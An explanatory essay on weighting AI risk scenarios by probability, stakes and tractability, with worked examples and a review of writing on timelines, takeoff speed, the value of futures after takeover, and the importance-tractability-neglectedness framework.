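# Stakes and tractability in weighting AI risk scenarios

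## Why the most important scenario may not be the one to work on

AI systems might outdo human experts at nearly everything within two years, or it might take thirty. Once such systems exist, they might improve enormously within days or only over decades. Researchers choosing projects and funders choosing grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI have to decide which of these futures to prepare for, since work that suits one may be worth little in another.

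Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that policy work inside AI companies can pay off even if very powerful AI is close, whereas building a career or growing the field of AI safety pays off mostly if such AI is further away. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill add in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that outreach to high-school students seems much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans built on existing safety techniques look best if little time remains.

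Preparing only for the most likely future can neglect other futures that are together more likely. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, shows this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's figures imply a 28% chance that AI transforms the world during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. Planning only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore the other 65% and rule out both hedging against an early arrival and making use of a late one.

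The most dangerous scenario may not be the best one to work on, because people may be able to do little about it. How much is at stake in an outcome and how far effort can change that outcome are separate quantities.

### Scenarios, timelines and takeoff

A scenario is one of several mutually exclusive ways AI development could go, each with its own probability. Most writers sort scenarios by date or speed.

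Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level. The level has to be stated because writers use different ones. Taylor and MacAskill, at Forethought, date their scenarios by the full automation of AI research and development. Ord means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may be timing, from the first system with a particular capability to the death of every human.

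Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord counted a takeoff of days, weeks or months as fast and one of years or decades as slow. Short timelines and fast takeoff are often discussed together, but knowing when AI will reach human level does not tell us what happens afterwards. Ajeya Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that even people fairly sceptical of an AI catastrophe now often have timelines of five or ten years. People still disagree vastly about how imminent the danger is.

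Most of this literature is about the danger of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. But the future could also go badly without any AI system rebelling. For instance, a small group of people could use AI to stage a coup.

Marginal effort is one more unit of work or money on top of what others are already doing, such as another year of a researcher's time or another million dollars. A funder choosing where to give a grant needs to know what that grant would add, which may be very different from what the money already in the field has achieved on average.

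### The three factors

The value of a unit of marginal effort aimed at a scenario depends on three things. Probability is the chance that the scenario occurs. Stakes are the difference in value between the scenario's good outcome and its bad outcome. Tractability is the change in the scenario's chance of a good outcome that one more unit of effort brings, in percentage points. Then:

expected impact = probability × stakes × tractability

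This follows from the definition of expected value. Suppose a scenario's good outcome is worth G, its bad outcome is worth B, and it ends well with probability q. Its expected value is qG + (1 − q)B, which equals B + q(G − B). If one more unit of effort raises q by a small amount t, the expected value rises by t(G − B), which is tractability times stakes. That gain depends on the scenario occurring, which has probability p, so the expected gain from the extra effort is p × (G − B) × t.

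The middle result, stakes times tractability, is called leverage. Taylor and MacAskill at Forethought use the term for the expected impact of a strategy given that a particular scenario occurs. For work against AI takeover, they multiply how much the work reduces takeover risk by the value of a future without a takeover. These two factors correspond to tractability and stakes if a future after a takeover is worth about nothing. Multiplying leverage by the scenario's probability gives the formula above. The formula treats that probability as fixed, so it needs amending when the work itself affects which scenario occurs.

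### An example with two scenarios

Take fast takeoff and slow takeoff as the only two possibilities, with fictitious numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates.

Fast takeoff has a probability of 0.3. Its default chance of success, meaning the probability that it ends well without the extra effort under consideration, is 40%. Success is worth 100 on an arbitrary scale and failure is worth 0. Slow takeoff has a probability of 0.7 and a default chance of success of 80%. Success is also worth 100, but failure is worth 40, because in a slow takeoff people have time to repair some of their mistakes. A unit of effort aimed at fast takeoff raises the chance of success in that scenario by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for a unit aimed at slow takeoff.

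| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Default chance of success | 40% | 80% |
| Value of success | 100 | 100 |
| Value of failure | 0 | 40 |
| Stakes | 100 | 60 |
| Tractability (percentage points per unit of effort) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Leverage | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Expected impact | 0.03 | 0.126 |

The stakes are higher in fast takeoff, at 100 against 60, but a unit of effort has about four times as much expected impact in slow takeoff. With percentage points written as fractions, the expected impact is 0.7 × 60 × 0.003 = 0.126 in slow takeoff and 0.3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.03 in fast takeoff.

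Calculating the expected value of the whole future gives the same answer. Without any extra effort, fast takeoff is worth 40 on average and slow takeoff 88 (80% of 100 plus 20% of 40), so the total is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 88 = 73.6. A unit of effort on slow takeoff raises its chance of success to 80.3% and the total to 73.726, while a unit on fast takeoff raises the total only to 73.63.

Fast takeoff nonetheless accounts for most of the expected loss. A scenario's expected loss is its probability times the chance of failure times the stakes, which is 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18 for fast takeoff and 0.7 × 0.2 × 60 = 8.4 for slow takeoff. Someone who chose the scenario with the larger expected loss would work on fast takeoff, and would do only about a quarter of the good that the same effort could do on slow takeoff.

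Fast takeoff would rank first if a unit of effort added more than 0.42 percentage points to the chance of success in that scenario, instead of 0.1. With everything else unchanged, it would also rank first if its probability were above roughly 64%, or if its stakes were above 420 instead of 100. Two people could therefore agree on every value in the table and still work on different scenarios, because they disagree about what a year of research would achieve.

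The example also assumes that each unit of effort helps in only one scenario, but much real work helps in several, and its contributions add up. A safety technique that raised the chance of success by 0.1 points in fast takeoff and 0.2 points in slow takeoff would score 0.03 + 0.084 = 0.114, slightly less than the specialised work on slow takeoff. Delaney notes more generally that, in theory, people should weigh an action's impact across all timelines according to their likelihood.

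### How the question arose

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord remarked that people had discussed at length which takeoff speed was more likely, but had said less about which was more desirable and what followed from that. They advised aiming safety research at fast takeoff while trying to make a slow one happen.

Six years later, people working on the question still hadn't settled it. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo (posting as kokotajlod, 2020) wrote that his timelines had been shortening and that he and many colleagues were rethinking their priorities. He asked forum readers what, besides probability, should tilt plans towards short or long timelines. His one candidate was neglectedness, because if little time remains, few people may be working on AI safety, so each additional person counts for more. But he and his colleagues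 were very unsure which considerations mattered most or how they balanced.

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill set probability aside and compared leverage across three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They argued that the comparison has to include the value of the future someone helps to save, because that future may be worth more in some scenarios than in others. Earlier arguments about leverage had often focused on where people could reduce risk the most. Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their own numbers and thought the conceptual point about value was the more important result.

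In June 2026 Trevor Levin worked through a career decision of this kind for the newsletter Multiplier. Someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective, until the benefit runs out after 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would tie exactly, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven ordinary years.

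Levin then replaces the single date with a spread of "decision importance", the share of what matters that will be decided in each period. About 15% falls before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. The degree is now the better choice, because the student misses the first 15% but gains two fifths of the following 45%, which is 18%.

The last step is to ask when one person's work would make the most difference. Levin counts the years before 2029 three times as heavily as those from 2029 to 2036, because fewer people will be working on the problem and its details are easier to foresee. The years after 2036 count a third as heavily. The share before 2029 rises to about 44%, and the share for 2029 to 2036 is about 43%. The degree is now clearly the worse choice, because the student would give up 44% to gain 17%. Levin calls these multipliers leverage, though they are closer to tractability,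 since importance is already in the calculation. They are crude, adapted from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and Levin acknowledges that they may be totally wrong. Even so, they reverse the previous step's advice without any change in the forecast.

Calculations like this are uncommon. A planner needs to know which timelines are more likely and in which ones people can have more impact, and Delaney judges that likelihood "has received far more attention". The debate of late 2026 fits that description. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 below 50%, though not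 far below. In a July interview, published in August as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gave a median of 2038 for the broader milestone of transformative AI, with an 80% interval from about three years away to more than a hundred.

These figures give a planner more than one scenario to take seriously. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it counts on the crucial events coming in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. The figures don't measure how much a unit of effort would achieve if the early dates, or the late ones, turned out to be right.

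## Stakes: how much value depends on the outcome

A scenario's stakes are the value of its good outcome minus the value of its bad outcome, or G − B. In the two-scenario example, the stakes were 100 for fast takeoff and 60 for slow takeoff. Stakes don't depend on how probable either outcome is or on how much anyone can change that probability.

People discussing AI risk often use "stakes" to mean how bad the bad outcome would be, how likely it is, or how much value they expect to lose to it. Ranking scenarios by any of these can give a different order from ranking them by how much value depends on the outcome.

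### Badness, risk and expected loss

Suppose two scenarios both end in human extinction if they go badly, and extinction is worth 0. Avoiding extinction leads to a future worth 100 in the first scenario and 10 in the second. The stakes are therefore ten times higher in the first, even though the bad outcomes are equally bad.

The badness of an outcome can't measure the stakes on its own, because the zero point of a value scale is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that in expected utility theory, a utility function is unique only up to positive affine transformation. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change which choices come out best. The LessWrong reference page *Utility function* gives an example in which the step from vanilla to chocolate ice cream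 is worth 60% as much as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Such numbers show only how the steps compare. Adding 1,000 to every value in the takeoff example would make failure worth 1,000 in fast takeoff and 1,040 in slow takeoff, but the stakes would still be 100 and 60.

The scenarios have to share one scale. If a planner rated each scenario from 0 for its own worst outcome to 100 for its own best, every scenario would have stakes of 100, and the planner couldn't tell which ones had more at stake.

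Death tolls are also a poor measure of stakes. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% usually shouldn't matter much to plans, since even without extinction humans would lose control and the future would probably be much less good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency, and notes that they need not share a scale. Estimating stakes requires putting them on one, which takes a judgement about what is valuable.

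A high chance of catastrophe can lower the stakes. Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If humanity survives the present century, this rises to v/r, and since extinction is worth 0, v/r is the value that depends on survival. It equals the value of five centuries of human life at a risk of 20% per century, and of a thousand centuries at 0.1%. Survival is worth less when the risk is higher because humanity would probably face another catastrophe soon after escaping this one. Reducing this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore a hundred times as valuable when the risk per century is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

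This depends on the risk staying constant. If it is 20% now but 0.1% in every later century, surviving the present century is worth a thousand centuries again instead of five, although the chance of catastrophe this century hasn't changed. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils hypothesis" for the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall very low, and he doubts that the evidence supports it. But people who think both that the risk is very high and that an enormous future depends on surviving it have to assume something like this hypothesis.

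Ranking the scenarios by expected loss (18 for fast takeoff and 8.4 for slow takeoff) reverses their ranking by expected impact, because expected loss measures the gain from a complete solution rather than from one more unit of effort. Making success certain in fast takeoff would raise the expected value of the whole future from 73.6 to 91.6, but no funder has that option. Expected loss also depends on the default chance of success. If that chance were 90% instead of 40% in fast takeoff, the scenario's expected loss would fall from 18 to 3, even though its stakes would still be 100.

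### Hopeless, mediocre and terrible outcomes

If an AI takeover is certain whatever anyone does from now on, the stakes as defined here are still the full difference in value between a future with a takeover and one without, but tractability is zero. Leverage is then zero too, so the definition gives no reason to work on a hopeless case. Separating stakes from tractability also makes clear why the case is hopeless. If someone found a way to prevent the takeover, tractability would rise above zero and the size of the stakes would immediately matter. Expected loss would mislead a planner here because it is highest when failure is certain. In practice, the value of the good outcome is hard to estimate because that outcome has no chance of happening.

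Humanity could survive and still have a future far worse than the best feasible one. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a roughly worthless future this century, and that if it does, the future will on average be 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the best feasible future is worth 100, survival is worth only 10 on average. Eliminating the remaining risk would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, for an expected gain of 2. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72, and just raising the average from 10 to 12.5 would do as much good as eliminating the risk. Like expected losses, the gains of 2 and 72 assume complete solutions, and MacAskill sees doubts about tractability as the strongest argument against this line of thought.

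The value of 10 is an average over very different futures, and a planner could define success differently. Suppose one surviving civilisation in ten reaches a near-best future worth 100 and the rest achieve nothing. If success means survival, its probability is 80% and the stakes are 10. If success means a near-best future, its probability is 8% and the stakes are 100. The expected value is 8 either way. Leverage is also the same, as long as tractability is measured using the same definition of success as the stakes. Work that adds one percentage point to the chance of survival adds a tenth of a point to the chance of a near-best future, and 1% of 10 equals 0.1% of 100. Combining the stakes from one definition with the tractability from the other could overstate the value of the work tenfold.

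The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb. This rule ignores differences in value among the futures that avoid catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines an assumption that would justify it, that almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. That might be true if any decent civilisation eventually reached a near-best society, or if value had an upper limit that many good futures would approach. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care. Groups with different values may also divide the future's resources, so that some go to the best uses and others don't.

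A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, defends a weaker assumption. The commenter suggests that most of the things that could permanently move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. If that is right, treating the future as having only two possible outcomes, good and bad, is a fair approximation, but many futures in which humanity survives count as bad.

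Some failures would be worse than extinction, such as a future with suffering on an astronomical scale. The risk of such a future is called an s-risk. If extinction is worth 0, success 100 and the terrible future −50, then a scenario that ends in either success or the terrible future has stakes of 150. The definition works with negative values, but a third possible outcome makes it ambiguous. If the scenario can also end in extinction, the gaps between outcomes are 50, 100 and 150. Work that replaced the terrible future with extinction would gain 50 without making success more likely. A planner therefore has to specify which outcome the work makes less likely and which one takes its place.

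*S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* describes how priorities depend on the spread of possible futures. If there is a significant chance of very bad futures, preventing or mitigating them is very valuable whatever the odds of extinction. If very bad futures are unlikely and good ones vary enormously, turning moderately good futures into astronomically good ones could matter more than preventing extinction. MacAskill would give suffering perhaps four to ten times the weight of happiness, yet he suspects that work towards very good futures generally has priority over work on s-risks. He expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of terrible things. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, though that reason concerns tractability rather than stakes.

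### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

Some work changes how good success would be, whether or not it also changes how likely success is. Taylor and MacAskill call the benefit of reducing the risk of AI takeover "takeover impact", and the benefit of improving the future if no takeover happens "trajectory impact". Trajectory impact can come from work such as preventing AI-enabled coups or helping societies reason better.

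Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and count a future after takeover as 0. The expected value of the future is then PK. If some piece of work changes P to P′ and K to K′, the gain is:

P′K′ − PK = (P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

The term (P′ − P)K is takeover impact, the reduction in takeover risk times the value of a future without takeover. The term P′(K′ − K) is trajectory impact, the improvement in that value times the chance of avoiding takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effects of actions in the same way, but for existential catastrophes in general.

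With P at 80% and K at 10, removing one percentage point of takeover risk is worth 0.1. Raising K from 10 to 11 is worth 0.8. Doing both is worth 0.91, slightly more than the sum, because the increase in K also applies to the futures saved by reducing takeover risk.

The stakes of reducing takeover risk depend on how successfully other work improves the futures without takeover, and vice versa. If political reforms doubled K to 20, each percentage point of takeover risk removed would be worth twice as much, even if alignment researchers did nothing differently. If takeover were almost certain, improving the futures without takeover would be almost worthless.

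The two impacts can also have opposite signs. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical future in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. If survival without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, creating the government would lower the expected value of the future from 99 to 95.

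K also has to reflect the futures that the work saves. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1. The average future is worth 10. But 95% of catastrophes would happen in a badly run world, so anyone who prevents one has probably done it there. The futures they save are worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 on average, so using 10 would overstate the stakes about fivefold.

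If computers can in principle yield far more capability than people now get from them, takeover is likelier, but a good future could also be worth more. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* tentatively concludes that the worlds people save are still worth less than average. A planner can avoid the problem in the illustration by treating well-run and badly run worlds as separate scenarios with their own stakes.

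### The value of the future on three timelines

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated K for scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in near-best futures, which makes K roughly the probability of reaching one. They then split that probability into factors, each conditional on no AI takeover and on success on the earlier factors.

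To reach a near-best future, the world has to avoid extreme concentration of power over the next century or so, in which fewer than 20 people come to control nearly all its resources. It also has to avoid other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and war between great powers. Enough influential people must have values good enough that careful reflection would turn them into the right ones. Society must also avoid failures of reflection, such as locking in its values too early, and failures of aggregation, in which groups with different values can't reach good compromises. Taylor and MacAskill set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if these four conditions are met, to 1 for every date.

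| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
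| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the factors | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Multiplying Taylor's factors for 2045 gives 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.157, but the note has 0.14. MacAskill's published result for 2045 is off by only 0.001. The note reports that the future is worth 1.93 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2045 timeline by Taylor's estimate, and 1.58 times by MacAskill's. Recalculating from the factors gives about 1.75 and 1.62. The order of the three dates doesn't change, but Taylor and MacAskill agree more closely than the published ratios suggest.

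Both put 2035 highest because some dangers shrink with time while others grow. Taylor's figures for concentration of power show this pattern. They depend on the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. For the United States, this chance falls from 85% in the 2027 scenario to 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045, and the risk of a coup there, if it gains the advantage, falls from 22% to 10% and then 7%. For China, the chance of gaining the advantage rises from 10% to 30% and then 50%, and Taylor thinks extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely if it does. Combining these figures gives a risk of about 24% for 2027, 21% for 2035 and 27% for 2045, though Taylor entered 25% for 2045.

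Most of 2035's lead comes from the two factors that are hardest to estimate, values and reflection. With only the first two rows of the table, the future would be worth 4% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 timeline by Taylor's numbers and 6% more by MacAskill's. With all four rows, it would be worth 31% and 56% more. Taylor describes the figures for values and reflection as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about reflection. If Taylor had put the chance of avoiding a failure of reflection or aggregation in the 2035 scenario at 42% instead of 55%, the lead in Taylor's numbers would have disappeared.

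The authors had expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, because short ones seem so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much China's chances improve with time. They think that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timeline first. The estimate is better evidence that K may differ by a third or more between scenarios than it is for any particular ranking.

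Taylor and MacAskill also disagree by a factor of four or five about the level of K, mainly because Taylor thinks good-enough values are much more likely. This matters little for choosing between timelines, which depends only on ratios, but it matters a great deal for choosing between kinds of work. A lower K makes preventing takeover less valuable and leaves more room to improve futures in which no takeover happens.

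The stakes of work on improving those futures depend on P, the chance of avoiding takeover. Taylor and MacAskill give no figures for P, but they expect it to be higher on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem, society will know more, and takeoff will probably be slower. On the other hand, today's AI systems may be unusually safe because they learn from human text and so come to understand human values well. Very advanced AI is more likely to come from such systems if it arrives soon. How much anyone can reduce takeover risk on each timeline is a question of tractability.

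### What a future after takeover is worth

The estimate of K assigns a value of 0 to a future after AI takeover. Because it equates value with the chance of a near-best future, it also assigns 0 to every human future that is not near-best, so a permanent human dictatorship gets the same value as an AI takeover.

Tom Davidson disputes that equivalence in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that developers train AI systems to be honest and kind, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness. An AI takeover would show that training had failed, but perhaps more in getting AI to accept human control than in giving it decent values. A person who seized the world would probably be unusually ruthless and might be vengeful or sadistic. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad. He has some doubt because future systems may learn mostly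 from automated tasks that reward productivity, and may therefore waste large parts of the future. Even then, he would expect them to create a lot of value by human standards.

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* likewise considers it very unlikely, from many perspectives, that a future after takeover would be worth exactly zero. It counts a future as near zero if its value differs from zero by no more than 0.1% of the best feasible future's value. That margin is small even compared with MacAskill's estimates of K, and a takeover future could easily fall outside it.

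To see how this affects the stakes, let N be the chance of a near-best future without takeover, which is the product in the table. Let M be the value of a human future that falls short, and T the value of a future after takeover, with a near-best future at 1. Then:

stakes of preventing takeover = N + (1 − N)M − T

Taylor and MacAskill's estimate is the case in which M and T are both 0. If T is 0.03 and M stays at 0, Taylor's stakes fall moderately, to 0.18 for 2027, 0.24 for 2035 and 0.13 for 2045. MacAskill's fall to 0.014, 0.038 and 0.012, which raises the ratio of his 2035 stakes to his 2027 stakes from 1.6 to 2.8. If T is 0.05, MacAskill's stakes for 2027 and 2045 are negative, which would mean that preventing a takeover made the future worse on average.

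But it would be odd to give some value to a takeover and none to an imperfect human future. If M and T are equal, the formula reduces to N(1 − T), so the stakes shrink by the same proportion on every timeline and their ratio doesn't change. If an imperfect human future is worth more than a takeover, the stakes on different timelines become more similar. With M at 0.1 and T at 0, the stakes for 2035 exceed those for 2027 by only 20% on Taylor's numbers and 16% on MacAskill's.

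T could also differ between timelines. If learning from human text gives AI systems better values as well as making them safer, a takeover in 2027 by systems trained that way might leave a more valuable future than a takeover in 2045 by systems built differently. The stakes of preventing takeover would then be lower on the short timeline than the table implies.

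## Tractability: what it measures and how it is estimated

Tractability is the number of percentage points that one more unit of effort adds to a scenario's chance of a good outcome. Each point is worth 1% of the scenario's stakes. In the two-scenario example, tractability was 0.1 for fast takeoff and 0.3 for slow takeoff.

If q(E) is the chance of a good outcome when people put in E units of effort in total, then tractability is q(E + 1) − q(E). The effect of earlier units can be a poor guide to the effect of the next one. Ten early researchers may have answered the easiest questions and left harder ones for the eleventh, or they may have built tools that make the eleventh far more productive.

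### Whose effort, what kind and when

A tractability figure means little unless it specifies who is acting, what resource they are using and when. The head of safety at an AI company might delay a risky release with an hour's work, while an outside donor might not manage it with a million dollars. An expert's comments could change a draft law while a committee is still discussing it, but might do nothing once it has passed.

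O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, from a list of 105. They counted an area as tractable if spending about $10 million on it over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including securing the supply chain for AI systems and finding information that is stored in a model but missing from its answers. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. A funder with $10 million might therefore rate one of them as intractable, even though a government might get good value by spending $500 million on it.

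These ratings measure progress in a research area, and an area could advance quickly without making a catastrophe less likely. Some ratings also come from very few people. For example, the top-ranked area had three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

The tractability of an AI security problem depends as much on who works on it as on the amount of resources. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* finds that the most cost-effective priorities are shared foundations such as assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important priorities tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

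### Difficulty, solvability and neglectedness

Difficulty is the total amount of work a problem takes. Suppose researchers have spent 10,000 person-years on making advanced AI safe and have done 15% of what is needed. At the same average pace, the rest would take nearly 57,000 more. Tractability depends instead on how much an extra person-year would raise the chance of success. It would make almost no difference if there is time for only 20,000 more before dangerous systems arrive, or if other people are going to do 100,000 anyway. It matters most when the work might only just be finished in time, so a harder problem can be more tractable than an easier one.

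The 15% is hard to estimate. Someone who expects safety to come from many layers of precaution can count the layers already in place, while someone who thinks it depends on a theoretical idea nobody has had yet may give most past work no credit.

A problem can be solvable in principle and still have a tractability close to zero. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming on why Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there. Success would have brought a Nobel Prize and any amount of money, but nobody had a way to attack these problems. Even if physics allows teleportation, a researcher today wouldn't know where to begin.

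Neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem. It often makes extra effort more productive, because the easiest work hasn't been done yet. But people may also have neglected a problem because they could do little about it. One commenter on Kwa's post looked into adapting to extreme heat as a cause for donors and couldn't find any organisations to fund. The commenter also imagines an excellent plan to reduce air pollution in China that fails because rules on foreign funding prevent anyone from spending the money.

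### The three-ratio framework

Many people first meet the word "tractability" in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which funders use to compare causes. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a quantitative version for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It defines the three factors as ratios:

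importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels out the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Any other resource, such as a year of a researcher's time, can replace the dollar.

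In the slow takeoff scenario, for example, the default chance of success is 80%, so solving the whole problem means adding the missing 20 percentage points. With stakes of 60, that would be worth 12, or 0.12 for each 1% of the problem solved. A unit of effort adds 0.3 percentage points, which is 1.5% of the problem. If people are already putting 50 units of effort into slow takeoff, one more is a 2% increase, so each 1% increase solves 0.75% of the problem. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.75 by 2 gives 0.18, the same leverage as before.

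The table adds fast takeoff, with 10 units of effort already under way. The 50 and the 10 are invented, like the other figures in the example.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Units of effort already under way | 10 | 50 |
| Importance (good done per 1% of the problem solved) | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Framework tractability (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) | 0.017 | 0.75 |
| Neglectedness (% increase in effort per extra unit) | 10 | 2 |
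| Product (good done per extra unit) | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Tractability as defined here (percentage points per extra unit) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Slow takeoff is 45 times as tractable as fast takeoff by the framework's definition, but only three times as tractable by the definition used here. The framework measures the effect of a given percentage increase in effort, and a 1% increase is five times as much work in slow takeoff, where more people are already active. It also measures progress as a share of the problem. Since 1% of the problem is 0.2 percentage points in slow takeoff and 0.6 in fast takeoff, the same change in percentage points is three times as large a share in slow takeoff. Multiplying the original ratio of three by these factors of five and three gives 45.

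Tractability per unit of effort already includes neglectedness. If slow takeoff were receiving 25 units instead of 50, and the framework's tractability stayed at 0.75, one more unit would add 0.6 points instead of 0.3. A planner who also gave the scenario a bonus for being neglected would count the same advantage twice. Kwa calls the framework's tractability times neglectedness "absolute tractability", which is the percentage of the problem that each extra dollar solves.

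The framework's "importance" also differs from stakes. It depends on how much good a complete solution would do, which is the chance of failure times the stakes. This product is 60 for fast takeoff and 12 for slow takeoff. Multiplying each by its scenario's probability gives the earlier expected losses of 18 and 8.4.

The framework's tractability also depends on how the problem is defined. Another of Kwa's commenters points out that fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, yet nobody describes global undernourishment as more than 90% solved. People tend to define a problem as the part that remains. If a planner redefined the fast takeoff problem as raising the chance of success from 40% to 50%, instead of to 100%, the framework's tractability would be six times higher and the total value of a solution six times lower, but the good done per unit of effort would stay the same. Measuring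 progress in percentage points avoids this difficulty, provided the definition of a good outcome stays fixed.

### Kwa's hundredfold range

In Kwa's example, Amy thinks cause A is 300 times larger than cause B. Bernard agrees, but suggests that A might also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa argues that Bernard's suggestion is a very strong claim, because most problems that people seriously consider differ in tractability, as the framework defines it, by no more than a factor of 100. The scale used by 80,000 Hours, by contrast, allows for a factor of 10,000.

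The argument assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Kwa takes 10% per doubling as the baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10%. Kwa argued in 2022 that with a thousand times the effort, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard problem in mathematics. Few solvable problems should therefore be that intractable. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would need only one doubling for a complete solution, and such opportunities are rare.

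In the comments, Kwa gives one reason to expect logarithmic returns. Suppose a problem is solved once total effort passes an unknown threshold, which could be almost anywhere across many orders of magnitude. If every doubling of effort is equally likely to contain the threshold, each doubling adds the same chance of success. The baseline of 10% per doubling then means the threshold could be anywhere within the next ten doublings, a thousandfold range. For 1% per doubling, the range would have to cover a hundred doublings, or a factor of about 10 to the power of 30. Someone who gives a figure that low probably has a different reason, such as believing that no amount of effort would be enough.

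Logarithmic returns are a starting point for people who know little about a problem. One commenter calls them "essentially an ignorance prior" and gives the example of COVID vaccines. Doubling spending from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of vaccinating billions of people, but doubling it from $1 million to $2 million clearly would not have. The early money might have been useful if it had attracted more, but much more was obviously coming anyway.

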